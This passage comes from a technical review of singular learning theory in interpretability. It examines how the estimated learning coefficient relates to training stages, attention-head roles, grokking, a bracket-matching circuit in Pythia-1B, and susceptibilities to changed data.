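provided that τ is larger than ρ. The number of parameters doesn't appear explicitly. A low λ therefore limits how many different functions a region contains at coarse resolution, if the constants are not too large. The converse doesn't hold. A region with a high λ can also contain few distinguishable functions, as happens around a typical zero-output setting of the tanh network.

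### Which results depend on exact singularities

Most of the experiments need only averages over a posterior at a stated temperature. Vaintrob says this himself about work he admires, including Timaeus's measurements of attention heads and of responses to changed data. He and Nina Panickssery found that λ̂ distinguishes networks that memorise modular addition from those that generalise. None of these results assumes that λ̂ has converged to λ. Vaintrob criticises the explanation that a singularity causes what the experiments measure. For modular addition, he cites a mean-field calculation in which the leading term of the free energy comes from the distribution of weights across neurons.

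Tests against known values are affected more. The largest used deep linear networks, and Vaintrob lists only a few cases where exact singularities do control λ̂: highly symmetric tasks on linear models, shallow quadratic networks, and models with perhaps 20 parameters. Accurate estimates on deep linear networks show that the sampler works, but give little reason to think that λ̂ in a transformer reflects a singularity. Murfet also warned that deep linear networks are special and in some important ways less degenerate than nonlinear ones.

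Exact singularities matter most directly for predictions that extrapolate to other sample sizes, because the formula λ log n assumes one exponent for the whole range. For the loss w⁴ + 0.001·w², the free energy rises by 3.45 between n = 10⁴ and n = 10⁸. The exact λ of 1/2 predicts a rise of 4.61, and the approximate singularity's λ of 1/4 predicts 2.30. Experimenters can avoid choosing between these values by measuring λ̂ at many temperatures and integrating it over log n, which gives the change in free energy without assuming any singularity.

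The same measurements would test whether a singular description fits. If λ̂ stays level while nβ varies over several orders of magnitude, one exponent describes the region at those scales, even if an exact calculation would give a different value. If λ̂ keeps rising, as Vaintrob found for the tanh network, no single λ describes the region. A strong tether also makes λ̂ rise with nβ, whatever the landscape, so the experimenter would have to vary γ as well.

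Vaintrob thinks singularities do matter, but at fairly coarse scales and in low-dimensional parts of a network, such as the few frequencies used for modular addition. He thinks they become visible only after accounting for the bulk of ordinary modes. Murfet gave a similar picture in the interview, for a different reason. He expects most transitions to involve only some of the weights and some of the data, because a large model learns many things at once. His group estimates λ̂ for single attention heads partly to look for these transitions.

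## Can the learning coefficient show when structure forms in training?

Developmental interpretability rests on the claim that a network acquires its internal structure in stages, and that the estimated coefficient λ̂ changes during each stage. If the claim is right, one can plot λ̂ over training and look for new circuits where it changes. But estimating λ̂ takes a lot of compute: about 200 hours on a graphics processor to track it throughout the training of one small language model. The method is useful only if it leads to structure that nobody had found by other means, and if curves that take less compute, such as the loss, don't show the same thing.

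### Why plateaus might separate stages

Between phase transitions, a Bayesian posterior stays in one basin and λ stays level. If ordinary training behaves similarly, λ̂ should change while new structure forms, then level off until the next change.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites as evidence for this analogy a 2023 experiment by Zhongtian Chen and co-workers on the toy model of superposition. The model is a tiny autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. If that layer has two neurons, one can draw each feature as an arrow in a plane, and the tips of the arrows form a polygon. During training the arrangement may change from a line to a triangle and then to a square. Chen and co-workers found that both the Bayesian posterior and gradient descent moved rapidly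 between such arrangements, and that λ̂ changed suddenly when they did.

The polygons are visible in a plot of the weights, so they could be found without λ̂. The experiment mattered because it connected a change in λ̂ to a known change in structure. Larger networks have no comparable plot that shows their structure.

### Stages in two small transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained two transformers, the architecture behind current language models. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated λ̂ at many checkpoints, smoothed the curve, and placed a boundary wherever its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. They looked for changes in the model only after placing these boundaries, which divided training into five stages.

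| Training steps | Change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts using positions and learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| 6,500–8,500 | Two first-layer heads begin to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Two second-layer heads complete the induction circuit |
| 17,000–50,000 | None found |

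Separate measurements support each of the first four rows. For instance, deleting the model's position information barely changed the loss before step 900 but raised it afterwards. In the fourth stage, the model became much better at predicting the 500th token of a text relative to the 50th, as one would expect from a circuit that copies earlier patterns.

The boundaries only partly match the changes in structure. The last stage takes up about two thirds of training, and Hoogland and colleagues found nothing significant in it. The heads that later form the induction circuit also began to read from one another's output during the second stage, before their attention patterns changed, and no boundary marks that event. A stricter test of the boundaries would count how often the same measurements change at randomly chosen times.

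The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression in context. Each input was a series of examples (x, y) generated by a hidden linear rule, and the network had to predict the next y. In the first 1,000 steps, it learned to always answer close to zero, which is the best guess for a network that ignores the examples. By step 40,000 it was using them. In the next two stages, which ended at steps 126,000 and 320,000, it got worse on unusually large inputs while still improving on typical ones. Again, nothing significant turned up in the fifth stage.

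λ̂ fell sharply during the third and fourth of these stages. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this was partly because many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank towards zero, so that the parameters they multiply stopped mattering. In an exact version of this effect, a layer loses one dimension of its output and thereby makes 256 weights in the next layer irrelevant, which lowers λ by 128. The real weights only came close to zero, so the exact calculation doesn't apply.

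A falling λ̂ doesn't fit the usual account, in which training moves towards more accurate and more complex solutions. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues regard a full explanation as an open problem.

### Would the loss have shown the same stages?

In the regression network, the first two boundaries between training stages are clearly visible in the loss curve. The estimated learning coefficient λ̂ reveals more than the loss does in the language model, where the loss curve doesn't clearly show the boundaries.

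However, a better-chosen loss can reveal some of the language model's stages. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) scored the same model on how closely its predictions matched those of simpler transformers, with one layer or none. These scores highlight the periods when the model behaves like a simpler one. But researchers must already suspect this resemblance to choose such a loss, whereas they can compute λ̂ without such a guess.

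The other obvious way to look for these boundaries is to measure curvature. In the regression network, the trace of the Hessian (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and its largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries. In the language model, Wang and colleagues found that the trace revealed the first and third boundaries but not the second, where λ̂ begins to fall.

The stages are fairly reproducible, but their boundaries depend on how λ̂ is estimated. Hoogland and colleagues found the first four language stages in all five of their training runs, which used different random starting weights and data orders. The last stage split further in three of them. Wang and colleagues repeated the training with three new seeds and report that λ̂ for the whole model never fell in some runs, so the third stage was missing. When they estimated λ̂ on several other kinds of text,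 the boundaries of that stage also moved from steps 6,500 and 8,500 to about 5,500 and 8,000. They attribute the shift mainly to a change in the sampler's nβ from 23 to 30, which affects the estimate but not the network.

### Telling attention heads apart

Wang and colleagues estimated a weight-refined coefficient for each of the language model's 16 attention heads to see which parts of the model were changing. They grouped the curves with a standard clustering algorithm and compared the groups with a classification of the heads by behaviour.

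They classified most heads by ablation, replacing a head's output with its average and examining the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a set of 100,000 text samples. Two heads attended to the previous token, one to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other eleven had memorised multigrams, common token sequences that may have gaps, such as "neither … nor".

The groups largely matched the types. In the second layer, every clustering algorithm separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. In the first layer, one multigram head tended to be grouped with the previous-token and current-token heads. Wang and colleagues chose the number of groups by eye, but groups fitted to the original run also classified most heads correctly in the three new runs, two of which had only one induction head.

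At the end of training, second-layer heads with a high λ̂ had memorised many multigrams, while those with a low λ̂ followed simple rules such as copying an earlier pattern or closing a bracket.

So far, λ̂ had only recovered types that researchers already knew, but the data-refined coefficient revealed a new difference between the two induction heads. They had almost the same λ̂ on general text, but one had a much higher λ̂ on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code. They then confirmed this by ablating each head. The worst-affected predictions involved repeated punctuation and special characters more often for this head than for the other. The λ̂ curves on code also suggested that the specialised head formed several thousand steps after the other, and the ablations confirmed that order.

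Ablation generally takes less compute than estimating λ̂, and it alone might have sorted the heads nearly as well. Wang and colleagues tracked how much the loss rose when they replaced each head's output with its output on a different text. By the end of training, this score ranked the heads in nearly the same order as λ̂, and the Hessian trace gave a similar ranking. Ablation was better at singling out a head that attended to spaces early in training, while λ̂ was better at distinguishing the current-token head and the induction head that specialised in code.

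Wang and colleagues take the agreement between λ̂ and the Hessian trace as a sign that neither measurement is badly wrong, because the two use different procedures. But some of the agreement may arise because λ̂ is measuring ordinary curvature. With their settings, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, the earlier formula for a bowl gives a direction nearly its full share of λ̂ only if its curvature is well above 7. Directions with much smaller curvatures contribute in proportion to those curvatures, as they do to the trace.

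### The multigram circuit

In the most direct case of using λ̂ to find new structure, Wang and colleagues found a circuit in this model. They reasoned that complicated multigrams, such as nested brackets, might require heads in both layers to work together, and that this might displace simpler patterns the heads had memorised earlier.

To look for such displacement, they measured how much information about simple patterns each head held. They trained a one-layer transformer, which can predict only fairly simple multigrams, and used its predictions in place of real text when estimating λ̂ for each head. These estimates resembled the ones for ordinary text early in training, but fell relative to them around the third stage.

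The fall was especially large in the first-layer multigram heads, which was surprising because ablation showed that these heads mainly helped predict multigrams throughout training. Wang and colleagues guessed that the heads had begun to pass information to multigram heads in the second layer instead of making simple predictions themselves, and they checked this in three ways.

The first check compared ablations at steps 8,500 and 50,000. At step 8,500, one first-layer head helped to complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transformation". By step 50,000, it helped to close brackets, as did a head in the second layer. Another first-layer head had predicted "ago" in phrases like "years ago". A second-layer head later made that prediction instead, and the first-layer head continued to predict "ago" only to complete words like "Santiago".

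They then used path patching, which restricts an ablation's effect to one route through the network. They ablated the first-layer multigram heads and let the effect reach the output only through the second-layer bracket head. On sentences with nested brackets, the loss began to rise at about the time they had estimated from λ̂. With unnested brackets, the effect was small by the end of training.

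Finally, they measured how strongly each second-layer head's weights read from the directions each first-layer head writes to. For multigram heads, these scores rose together during the fourth stage.

The path patching is the strongest evidence that the circuit exists, because it shows that the model's handling of nested brackets depends on the connection. But the researchers used λ̂ to decide which heads to test and when. Ablation scores measured against the one-layer model's predictions might have pointed to the same heads with less computation. The Hessian trace looks less promising as a substitute, since it was too noisy to interpret when Wang and colleagues measured it on code.

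### A solution that forms and then disappears

Some structure exists only for part of training. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, studied a network that first learns a general method and then stops using it. The task was again in-context linear regression, but the hidden rules came from a fixed list of M rules, each made of eight numbers. The general method is ridge regression, which fits a new rule to the examples with a mild pull towards zero and works equally well for rules outside the list. The network can also memorise the list and average its rules, giving more weight to those that fit the examples so far.

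Carroll and colleagues trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on rule lists of different lengths. The finished networks behaved as if they had memorised the list when it had up to 128 rules, and used something close to ridge regression when it had 362 or more. With 16 to 128 rules, the networks first approached ridge regression during training and then turned towards memorisation, and their loss on new rules fell and then rose.

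λ̂ played no part in this discovery. An earlier group had already seen the rise in loss on new rules. Carroll and colleagues then collected the outputs of all their networks on the same 512 sequences, at checkpoints throughout training, and computed the directions in which these outputs varied most. The second direction corresponded to the difference between memorising and ridge regression, although the calculation had no information about either method. This suggests that one can sometimes find a hidden alternative solution from outputs alone, without any estimate of the loss landscape.

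They used λ̂ to test an explanation. Suppose memorising gives a loss lower by Δℓ but has a λ higher by Δλ. A Bayesian learner prefers ridge regression until

log(n)/n < Δℓ/Δλ,

and memorisation after that. A longer list shrinks Δℓ, because ridge regression becomes nearly optimal, and should raise Δλ, because there is more to memorise. Both changes delay the switch. In the earlier example, with a Δℓ of 0.01 and a Δλ of 10, the switch came at about 9,100 samples. Halving Δℓ and doubling Δλ moves it to about 43,000.

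The estimates partly agree with this account. Among networks that had memorised their lists, λ̂ rose with the length of the list, and passed the value for ridge regression at about the length where the temporary solution began to appear. But λ̂ stopped rising once lists were longer than 32 rules. Carroll and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that the networks may not have fully learned the memorising solution. They measured λ̂ only in fully trained networks, so the value for ridge regression comes from networks with long lists, not from the temporary solution itself.

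Simpler measures of complexity would predict the same trend. Storing 16 rules takes 128 numbers and storing 128 rules takes 1,024, so memorising becomes more complex as the list grows. The learning coefficient would add more if it predicted when the switch happens. However, the theory implies that every network should eventually memorise its list, given enough data, and networks with long lists never switched away from ridge regression. Carroll and colleagues consider too little training, limited capacity and a real difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as possible reasons, but could not settle on one.

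### Grokking as a move between basins

Grokking goes in the opposite direction, from memorising to generalising. Carroll and colleagues note that their trade-off doesn't account for it, because both solutions fit the training data and the later one is less complex. If the losses are equal, the leading terms of the free energy favour the solution with the lower λ at every sample size. These terms can therefore explain which solution a Bayesian learner should prefer, but not why a network first spends thousands of steps at the other one.

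The usual test case is addition modulo p. Panickssery and Vaintrob used this task in 2023 to compare networks that memorise with networks that generalise. In *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, Lakkapragada (2025) reports that the estimated learning coefficient, λ̂, grew linearly with p in Panickssery and Vaintrob's generalising networks.

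Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, tracked λ̂ during training in two-layer networks with a squaring activation function. Their main experiment used p = 53, 1,024 hidden neurons and 100 random seeds. After the networks memorised the training pairs, λ̂ climbed to a peak, then fell as accuracy on the held-out pairs rose. The pattern persisted when they varied p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay, which pushes weights to be small.

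Cullen and colleagues estimated λ̂ from the training data alone, and it gave information that training accuracy did not. In practice, a held-out test set shows the same transition with less computation. The Hessian trace also needs only training data, and it would have been enough to detect grokking, because it peaked before the transition and fell during it, just as λ̂ did. The two diverged only after the network had generalised, when λ̂ kept falling and the trace began to rise. Cullen and colleagues interpret this as the network becoming simpler overall but more sharply curved in the directions it still uses.

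Cullen and colleagues also derive formulas for λ, which they present as support for a move from a basin with a high λ to one with a low λ. With K hidden neurons, λ is K(3p − 1)/2 for a generalising solution and at most pK/2 for a memorising one. For the main experiment, these formulas give 80,896 and at most 27,136, so the generalising solution has the higher value, which is the opposite of what they are meant to support. The two formulas aren't really comparable, though, because the memorising one assumes that the first layer is frozen and counts only changes to the output weights.

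The larger figure is also too high for this task. It is half of 161,792, the supposed number of independent directions in which the network's function can change. But with 53² possible inputs and 53 outputs for each, the network has only 148,877 output values, so its function can change in at most that many independent directions. Cullen and colleagues describe the formula as a reference value that real networks may fall below. Their experiments confirmed its broader prediction that the final λ̂ grows linearly with both p and K.

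Networks of every width K eventually generalised, but the wider ones ended with a higher λ̂. This complicates the idea of a single simple solution, because the wider networks evidently didn't settle on a small network's solution and leave the extra neurons unused.

Memorising doesn't always go with a higher λ̂ either. In a side experiment on fitting sine waves, Lakkapragada compared a wide ReLU network, which memorised, with a regression on sine and cosine functions, which generalised. The network had the lower λ̂. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't contradict the modular-addition experiments, but it does show that a low λ̂ isn't a general sign of generalisation.

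*Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) also explains grokking as a competition between free energies, but it replaces λ with half the number of active parameters and notes that the true value of λ may be much smaller. Its model also explicitly penalises active parameters, so it would favour a sparse solution even without any singular geometry. Mean-field theorists have described grokking as a first-order phase transition without using λ.

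### Can free energy predict the delay?

Lakkapragada tested whether free energy could predict how long grokking takes. The idea comes from the Arrhenius law in chemistry, under which a reaction slows exponentially as the energy barrier between the starting materials and the products rises. The proposed version for networks was

waiting time ∝ exp(β_eff · ΔF), with ΔF = F(before) − F(after),

where β_eff is an effective inverse temperature that depends on settings such as the learning rate and batch size.

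Lakkapragada trained 500 small networks on addition modulo 53, using 40 per cent of the pairs, and 168 of the networks grokked. Among these, the logarithm of the waiting time tended to fall as ΔF rose, but a straight-line fit explained little of the variation. Lakkapragada considers the negative slope consistent with the hypothesis. However, the printed formula predicts a positive slope when β_eff is positive. Lakkapragada also states that ΔF is negative, which by the printed definition would mean that free energy rises during grokking. It is therefore unclear which result would have counted against the hypothesis.

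A second test used the smoothed loss curve to detect transitions in 60 toy models of superposition. This time the slope was positive, but it became negative under a cruder detection method. Lakkapragada judged the test inconclusive.

Even a clean result would not have tested the Arrhenius law, because ΔF is only the difference in free energy between the two endpoints, and the law depends on the barrier between them. Diamond has a higher free energy than graphite at room temperature and pressure, but a high barrier keeps it from turning into graphite on any human timescale. Two networks could also have the same ΔF and very different waiting times. Lakkapragada says the next step is a method for estimating the barrier.

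### Does λ̂ grow with the difficulty of a problem?

Lakkapragada also measured how λ̂ changes as a problem gets harder, in three families of models. In the first, a linear network had to reproduce a 100 × 100 matrix as a product of two matrices with an inner dimension of r. The earlier count gave r(2d − r) regular directions. λ is half that number, which is 100r − 0.5r² when d = 100. Ignoring any constant term, the curve fitted to the estimates was 87.3r − 0.43r². It has the right shape, but both coefficients are about 13 or 14 per cent too small.

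The second family consisted of ReLU autoencoders whose 100-dimensional inputs lay in a subspace of dimension r. The estimate λ̂ rose almost linearly with r (R² = 0.998). No theory had predicted this, and Lakkapragada knew of no similar result for such networks.

The third family, polynomials, should have been the easiest, because a polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so λ is (d + 1)/2. Lakkapragada used 500 data points to fit each polynomial, with degrees from 1 to 1,000. λ̂ was below the theoretical value, and lower still when the inputs covered a narrower interval. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so they never coincide on an interval. This rules out Lakkapragada's explanation, that limiting the inputs creates singularities because different polynomials can then agree on the whole interval.

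A better explanation for the low estimates is that most coefficients have almost no effect on the loss. If the inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, the term x¹⁰⁰ is never larger than about 10⁻³⁰, and no realistic amount of data could determine its coefficient. A narrower interval makes more of the high powers negligible. The sample size also matters, because 500 points can determine at most 500 coefficients, so λ on the training loss cannot exceed 250 even when the polynomial has 1,001 coefficients. The low estimates therefore reflect effective degeneracy in a model that has no singularities when given unlimited data from the same interval.

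## Do the geometric measurements agree with circuits found by intervention?

In the small transformer with the multigram circuit, researchers used λ̂ to decide which heads to ablate, so they did not find the circuit independently of the geometry. A stricter test is to find a circuit by intervention alone and then measure the geometry of every component, including those outside the circuit. In November 2026 Ji and colleagues published the first such comparison for a pretrained language model, Pythia-1B. The geometric measurements and ablation results agreed to some extent, but ordinary curvature accounted for nearly all of the agreement.

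### A circuit for matching brackets

The task is to close nested brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the only legal closing bracket is "}". A simple algorithm solves it with a stack, a list of the brackets that are still open. The algorithm adds each opening bracket to the end of the list and removes it when the matching closing bracket appears. The last item on the list determines which closing bracket may come next. Because the algorithm is known, researchers can calculate quantities such as the nesting depth exactly at every position and check whether the network represents and uses them.

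Pythia-1B has only partly learned the task. With four types of bracket, its top prediction is correct at 59.5 per cent of the positions where a closing bracket comes next. Most of its errors are opening brackets, which are usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the correct one first 86 per cent of the time.

The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one MLP (a block of ordinary neurons), which makes 144 components. Ji and colleagues ablated each one, then restored components one at a time to an ablated model until it regained 80 per cent of the original preference for the correct bracket over a wrong one. After further tests, including path patching, they assigned 26 components to five stages: encoding the current bracket, updating the stack, reading the required type, choosing the matching closer and shaping the final prediction.

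They tested the circuit on new strings. Eight of the components write the contents of the stack into 24 directions of the network's activity. Removing those directions from the components' outputs lowered accuracy from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent, while removing 24 random directions left it between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

### Why weights and outputs should agree

A component's weights affect the rest of the network only through the component's output. If researchers change the weights, record the new output and insert it into the original network, they get the same predictions as from the changed network. Every weight change is therefore equivalent to an intervention on the output. Ablation tests one such intervention, setting the output to zero, while λ̂ averages over many small random ones.

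Even so, an exact λ need not reflect how much a component matters. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts the value sθ with noise of variance one, where the trained θ is 1. The divergence from the trained model's predictions is ½s²(θ − 1)², so λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s. Setting θ to zero raises the divergence to s²/2, which is 0.005 for s = 0.1 and 50 for s = 10. An estimate λ̂ at finite temperature can differ between these cases because it still depends on the curvature, s². Agreement between λ̂ and ablation may therefore indicate that λ̂ has not converged to λ.

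### Staying where predictions are preserved

Ji and colleagues decided in advance to count a displacement of the weights only if the predictions diverged by at most 0.02, the loss changed by at most 0.1 and accuracy by at most two percentage points. They measured displacements relative to the typical size of the weights in each matrix, so a radius r of 0.1 moves a weight by about a tenth of that size. They measured the loss along random directions and estimated the full distribution of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 saved checkpoints.

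Inside this region the loss is very nearly quadratic. In a panel of 33 components at r = 0.1, the average loss typically differed from its quadratic approximation by 0.65 per cent. Ji and colleagues also estimated that, at a high inverse temperature, the non-quadratic part of the loss typically contributes 0.03 per cent of λ̂.

This result shows that directions like the one in w⁴, where the loss has no curvature but eventually rises, contribute very little at these scales. The components may still be degenerate. A direction in which the weights can change freely adds nothing to either the true loss or the quadratic approximation, so curvature alone accounts for it correctly.

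### Agreement at the end of training

For the final checkpoint, Ji and colleagues estimated λ̂ with a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed move so that its samples follow the intended distribution. The estimates ranked the components much as ablation did, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The correlation was 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

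On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among heads it was slightly negative. The natural sample was small, with 177 scored positions against 5,493 in the synthetic sample, and the researchers had not identified the circuit on such text. But the circuit operates there too, since removing the stack directions lowered accuracy from 83.6 to 58.2 per cent. Reducing each output by only 1 per cent, instead of ablating it, gave a correlation of 0.19, so the severity of ablation does not explain the mismatch. A more likely reason is that λ̂ averages over all directions in a component's weights, while ablation follows just one.

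The correlation of 0.64 is not evidence for singular geometry either, because the same λ̂ had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the total curvature (the Fisher trace). At the settings used, τr² was 10, and a typical first-layer head had a λ̂ of about 0.5 despite having 2.1 million parameters. Doubling r multiplied the estimates by 3.86, close to the factor of 4 expected if λ̂ is proportional to the Fisher trace. Cullen and colleagues also found that λ̂ for a single grokked network changed steadily with the logarithm of the tether strength γ.

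The ranking also depends on the units. When Ji and colleagues moved all weights by the same absolute amount instead of in proportion to their typical size, the correlation with ablation rose to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. On the synthetic strings, the rank correlation between the two sets of estimates was only 0.72. An exact λ would be the same in either units. Wang and colleagues argued that estimates for attention heads are probably in the right order even if their values are wrong. The Pythia-1B result weakens that argument, although the two priors also differed in overall scale.

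### Agreement during training

A method for detecting new circuits also has to show when a component's role changes. Ji and colleagues measured how changes in each component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints correlated with changes in its ablation effect, controlling for loss, weight size and training step. The median correlation was 0.51 overall, 0.56 for the circuit's components and 0.49 for the others.

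Much of this correlation reflects a trend across the whole model. Replacing each component's ablation effect with the median effect of all 144 components left the correlation almost unchanged, at 0.50. Using the effect of a randomly chosen other component instead lowered it to 0.26. A component's Fisher trace therefore carries some information specific to that component, but it mostly follows the general course of training.

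A component's Fisher trace can also change because of weights elsewhere in the network. Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that took a component's own weights, the earlier layers and the rest of the network from different checkpoints. The late rise in the trace came almost entirely from the earlier layers, which changed the component's input. The change in the component's own weights would usually have lowered the trace by itself. A rising trace for one attention head is therefore weak evidence that the head itself is learning.

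A much simpler measure, which Ji and colleagues call the gain Fisher, had a correlation with the ablation effect of 0.98 for levels and 0.97 for changes, and it was specific to each component. It is the curvature of the loss as one scales a component's whole output up or down. Once they controlled for it, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining relation to ablation (0.02 and 0.07). Ablation scales the same output all the way to zero, so the gain Fisher is in effect a very small ablation, and the result mainly shows that small and full ablations agree.

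When τr² is a million, the estimate is closer to a count of curved directions. Ji and colleagues calculated this count from the curvatures, without sampling. It was more specific to each component than the Fisher trace, and its changes had a correlation of 0.47 with ablation for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for the circuit's own components. Ji and colleagues explain that the circuit's components grow stronger along directions that the data already constrain, just as a larger s in the earlier example leaves λ at 1/2.

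The count kept rising, about fourfold for each tenfold increase in τr² up to a million and faster after that, because the curvatures have no gap between large and negligible values. No single exponent therefore describes a component over this range. The lack of a gap also makes it hard to count directions by choosing a cutoff. Wang and colleagues tried this with the Hessian of their small transformer, but they had to set the cutoff arbitrarily and considered the results inconclusive.

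### Standard chains leave the region

Most published estimates come from SGLD, which has no fixed boundary. Ji and colleagues ran it on five components and on the full model, at four checkpoints with two chains each. The table shows three of the settings they tried. Displacement is the median over all these runs, relative to typical weight size. The loss is for the full model at the end of training, when the unperturbed model has a loss of 1.38.

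| Setting | Displacement | Loss along the chain |
|---|---|---|
| nβ = 1.77, very weak tether | 4.8 | 10.56 |
| nβ = 636, γ = 100 (standard) | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| γ = 1,000,000 | 0.08 | 1.41 |

In the first row, the model predicts about as badly as uniform guessing among its 50,304 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.83. In the second, the chain trains the model on the bracket strings, so the loss falls below its starting value and λ̂ is usually negative. Only the chains in the third row stay inside the region, but the tether is so strong that the loss barely affects the draws. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* lists the same three pitfalls for reinforcement learning: a chain may drift to generic behaviour, improve the model, or stay so close to the start that noise dominates.

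Most of the movement comes from the noise, which is far stronger at each step than the loss gradient. After s steps of size η, the noise alone spreads each weight by about √(ηs). For 160 steps of size 0.00001, that is 0.04, roughly three times a typical weight in the matrices tested. A billion-parameter model also has a very large number of directions in which the noise can move it.

Earlier estimates may have the same problem. For the small transformer, Wang and colleagues used steps of size 0.001 and γ = 200, which would spread a weight in a flat direction by about 0.07. Weights in a layer with 256 inputs, as in that model, commonly start training at around 0.06. For their whole-model estimates of Pythia, Urdshals and colleagues used a sampler that Ji and colleagues did not test, which adapts its steps. Such estimates can still be useful, since the λ̂ curves did match the head types. But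 they measure how a network responds to large random disturbances, and may not describe the geometry around the trained weights.

### Redundant heads

If two components can do the same job, ablating either one has little effect. Ji and colleagues illustrate this with the function f(a,b) = a + b − ab at a = b = 1. Setting either a or b to zero leaves f at 1, but setting both to zero gives 0. Near the trained setting, the squared error is u²v², where u and v are the changes in a and b. The error is zero when u = 0 or v = 0, which gives the familiar cross. If only one parameter varies, λ is 0 because the error stays at zero, but if both vary, λ is 1/2.

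The eight first-layer heads of Pythia-1B behave similarly for part of training. The table shows the drop in the model's preference for the correct bracket when Ji and colleagues ablated the heads together, the sum of the drops when they ablated each head alone, and the joint λ̂.

| Training step | Joint ablation | Sum of single ablations | Joint λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 1.07 |
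| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 1.80 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 3.90 |

At step 32,000, ablating single heads would suggest that the group hardly matters. Adding up the heads' Fisher traces doesn't help, since changes in that sum had a correlation of 0.71 with the summed effects of single ablations but 0.03 with the joint effect. Estimating λ̂ for the whole group doesn't help either, since the estimate more than doubled between the last two rows while the joint ablation effect fell by almost half. At these settings, the joint λ̂ is close to the sum of the single estimates because the Fisher trace of a group is exactly the sum of its members' traces. The joint λ̂ therefore can't show that one head would take over if another were ablated.

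### Did λ̂ add anything to curvature?

Within the region where predictions are preserved, the geometric measurements add almost nothing beyond curvature for Pythia-1B. Two results do go beyond curvature. In the first, Ji and colleagues measured how two components' outputs interact and compared this with the part of the effect of ablating both components that their individual effects don't explain. After they controlled for curvature, the correlation over time was about 0.15 for pairs in the circuit and 0.05 for control pairs, and it held up on three new batches of strings. But this measure isn't the learning coefficient, λ. In one of their worked examples, the interaction can have any strength while λ stays at 1.

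In the other result, estimates from the wandering SGLD chains rose over training along with the model's ability to represent the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket, with a correlation of 0.46 after controls. No measurement inside the region showed this relationship. Between neighbouring checkpoints, however, the correlation was 0.02, so the estimates followed a slow trend and did not show when the ability improved.

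These results come from one training run of one model on one synthetic task. A second batch of strings gave nearly the same results, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the inputs, but this is little evidence about other circuits. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) studies a promising second case, subject–verb agreement in Pythia-1B and in ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M. The smaller models reached a median accuracy of 96.9 per cent by step 2,000, and their accuracy then stayed fairly stable while the circuit continued to lose neurons. Measuring λ̂ and curvature over that later period would show whether either tracks changes in the circuit when behaviour is stable, and comparing the ten runs would help to separate a component's own role from the general trend of training.

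## What do a network's responses to changed data reveal?

Each component of Pythia-1B had a single λ̂, and ordinary curvature accounted for most of its value. A susceptibility is measured separately for each kind of data, such as computer code. It is the rate at which an average measured on the component changes when the training data shift slightly towards that kind. Researchers estimate it the same way as λ̂, by randomly sampling weights around the trained ones, without retraining the network.

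### Responses from fluctuations

An observable φ(w) is any number that one can compute from a parameter setting w, and ⟨φ⟩ is its average over the posterior. Suppose a small fraction h of the data is replaced with data of another kind. The loss becomes L + hΔL, where ΔL(w) is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the old. This multiplies the posterior weight of each setting by exp(−nβhΔL(w)), so settings that do relatively well on the new data gain weight and the others lose it. For small h the factor is about 1 − nβhΔL(w). After rescaling the weights to add up to one, the average changes at the rate

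d⟨φ⟩/dh = −nβ·(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ·Cov(φ, ΔL).

In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) divide this by nβ and define the susceptibility as χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL). Physicists call the result the fluctuation–dissipation relation. It means that one can learn how a system would respond to a push from how it fluctuates when left alone. Plummer's identity for changes in β has the same form.

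Four equally weighted draws are enough to see it work.

| Draw | ΔL | First observable | Second observable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| B | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The first observable averages 0.25, and its covariance with ΔL is 0.015. With nβ = 30, replacing 1 per cent of the data should lower the average by 30 × 0.01 × 0.015 = 0.0045. Reweighting the draws directly gives the same result: A's weight grows by 6 per cent, D's shrinks by 6 per cent, and the average falls to 0.2455. The second observable varies just as visibly, but its covariance with ΔL is zero, so its average doesn't change to first order.

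The formula fails for large changes. If half the data is replaced, it predicts an average of 0.025 for the first observable, which is lower than its value at any of the four draws. Direct reweighting gives 0.114.

### Reading a response matrix

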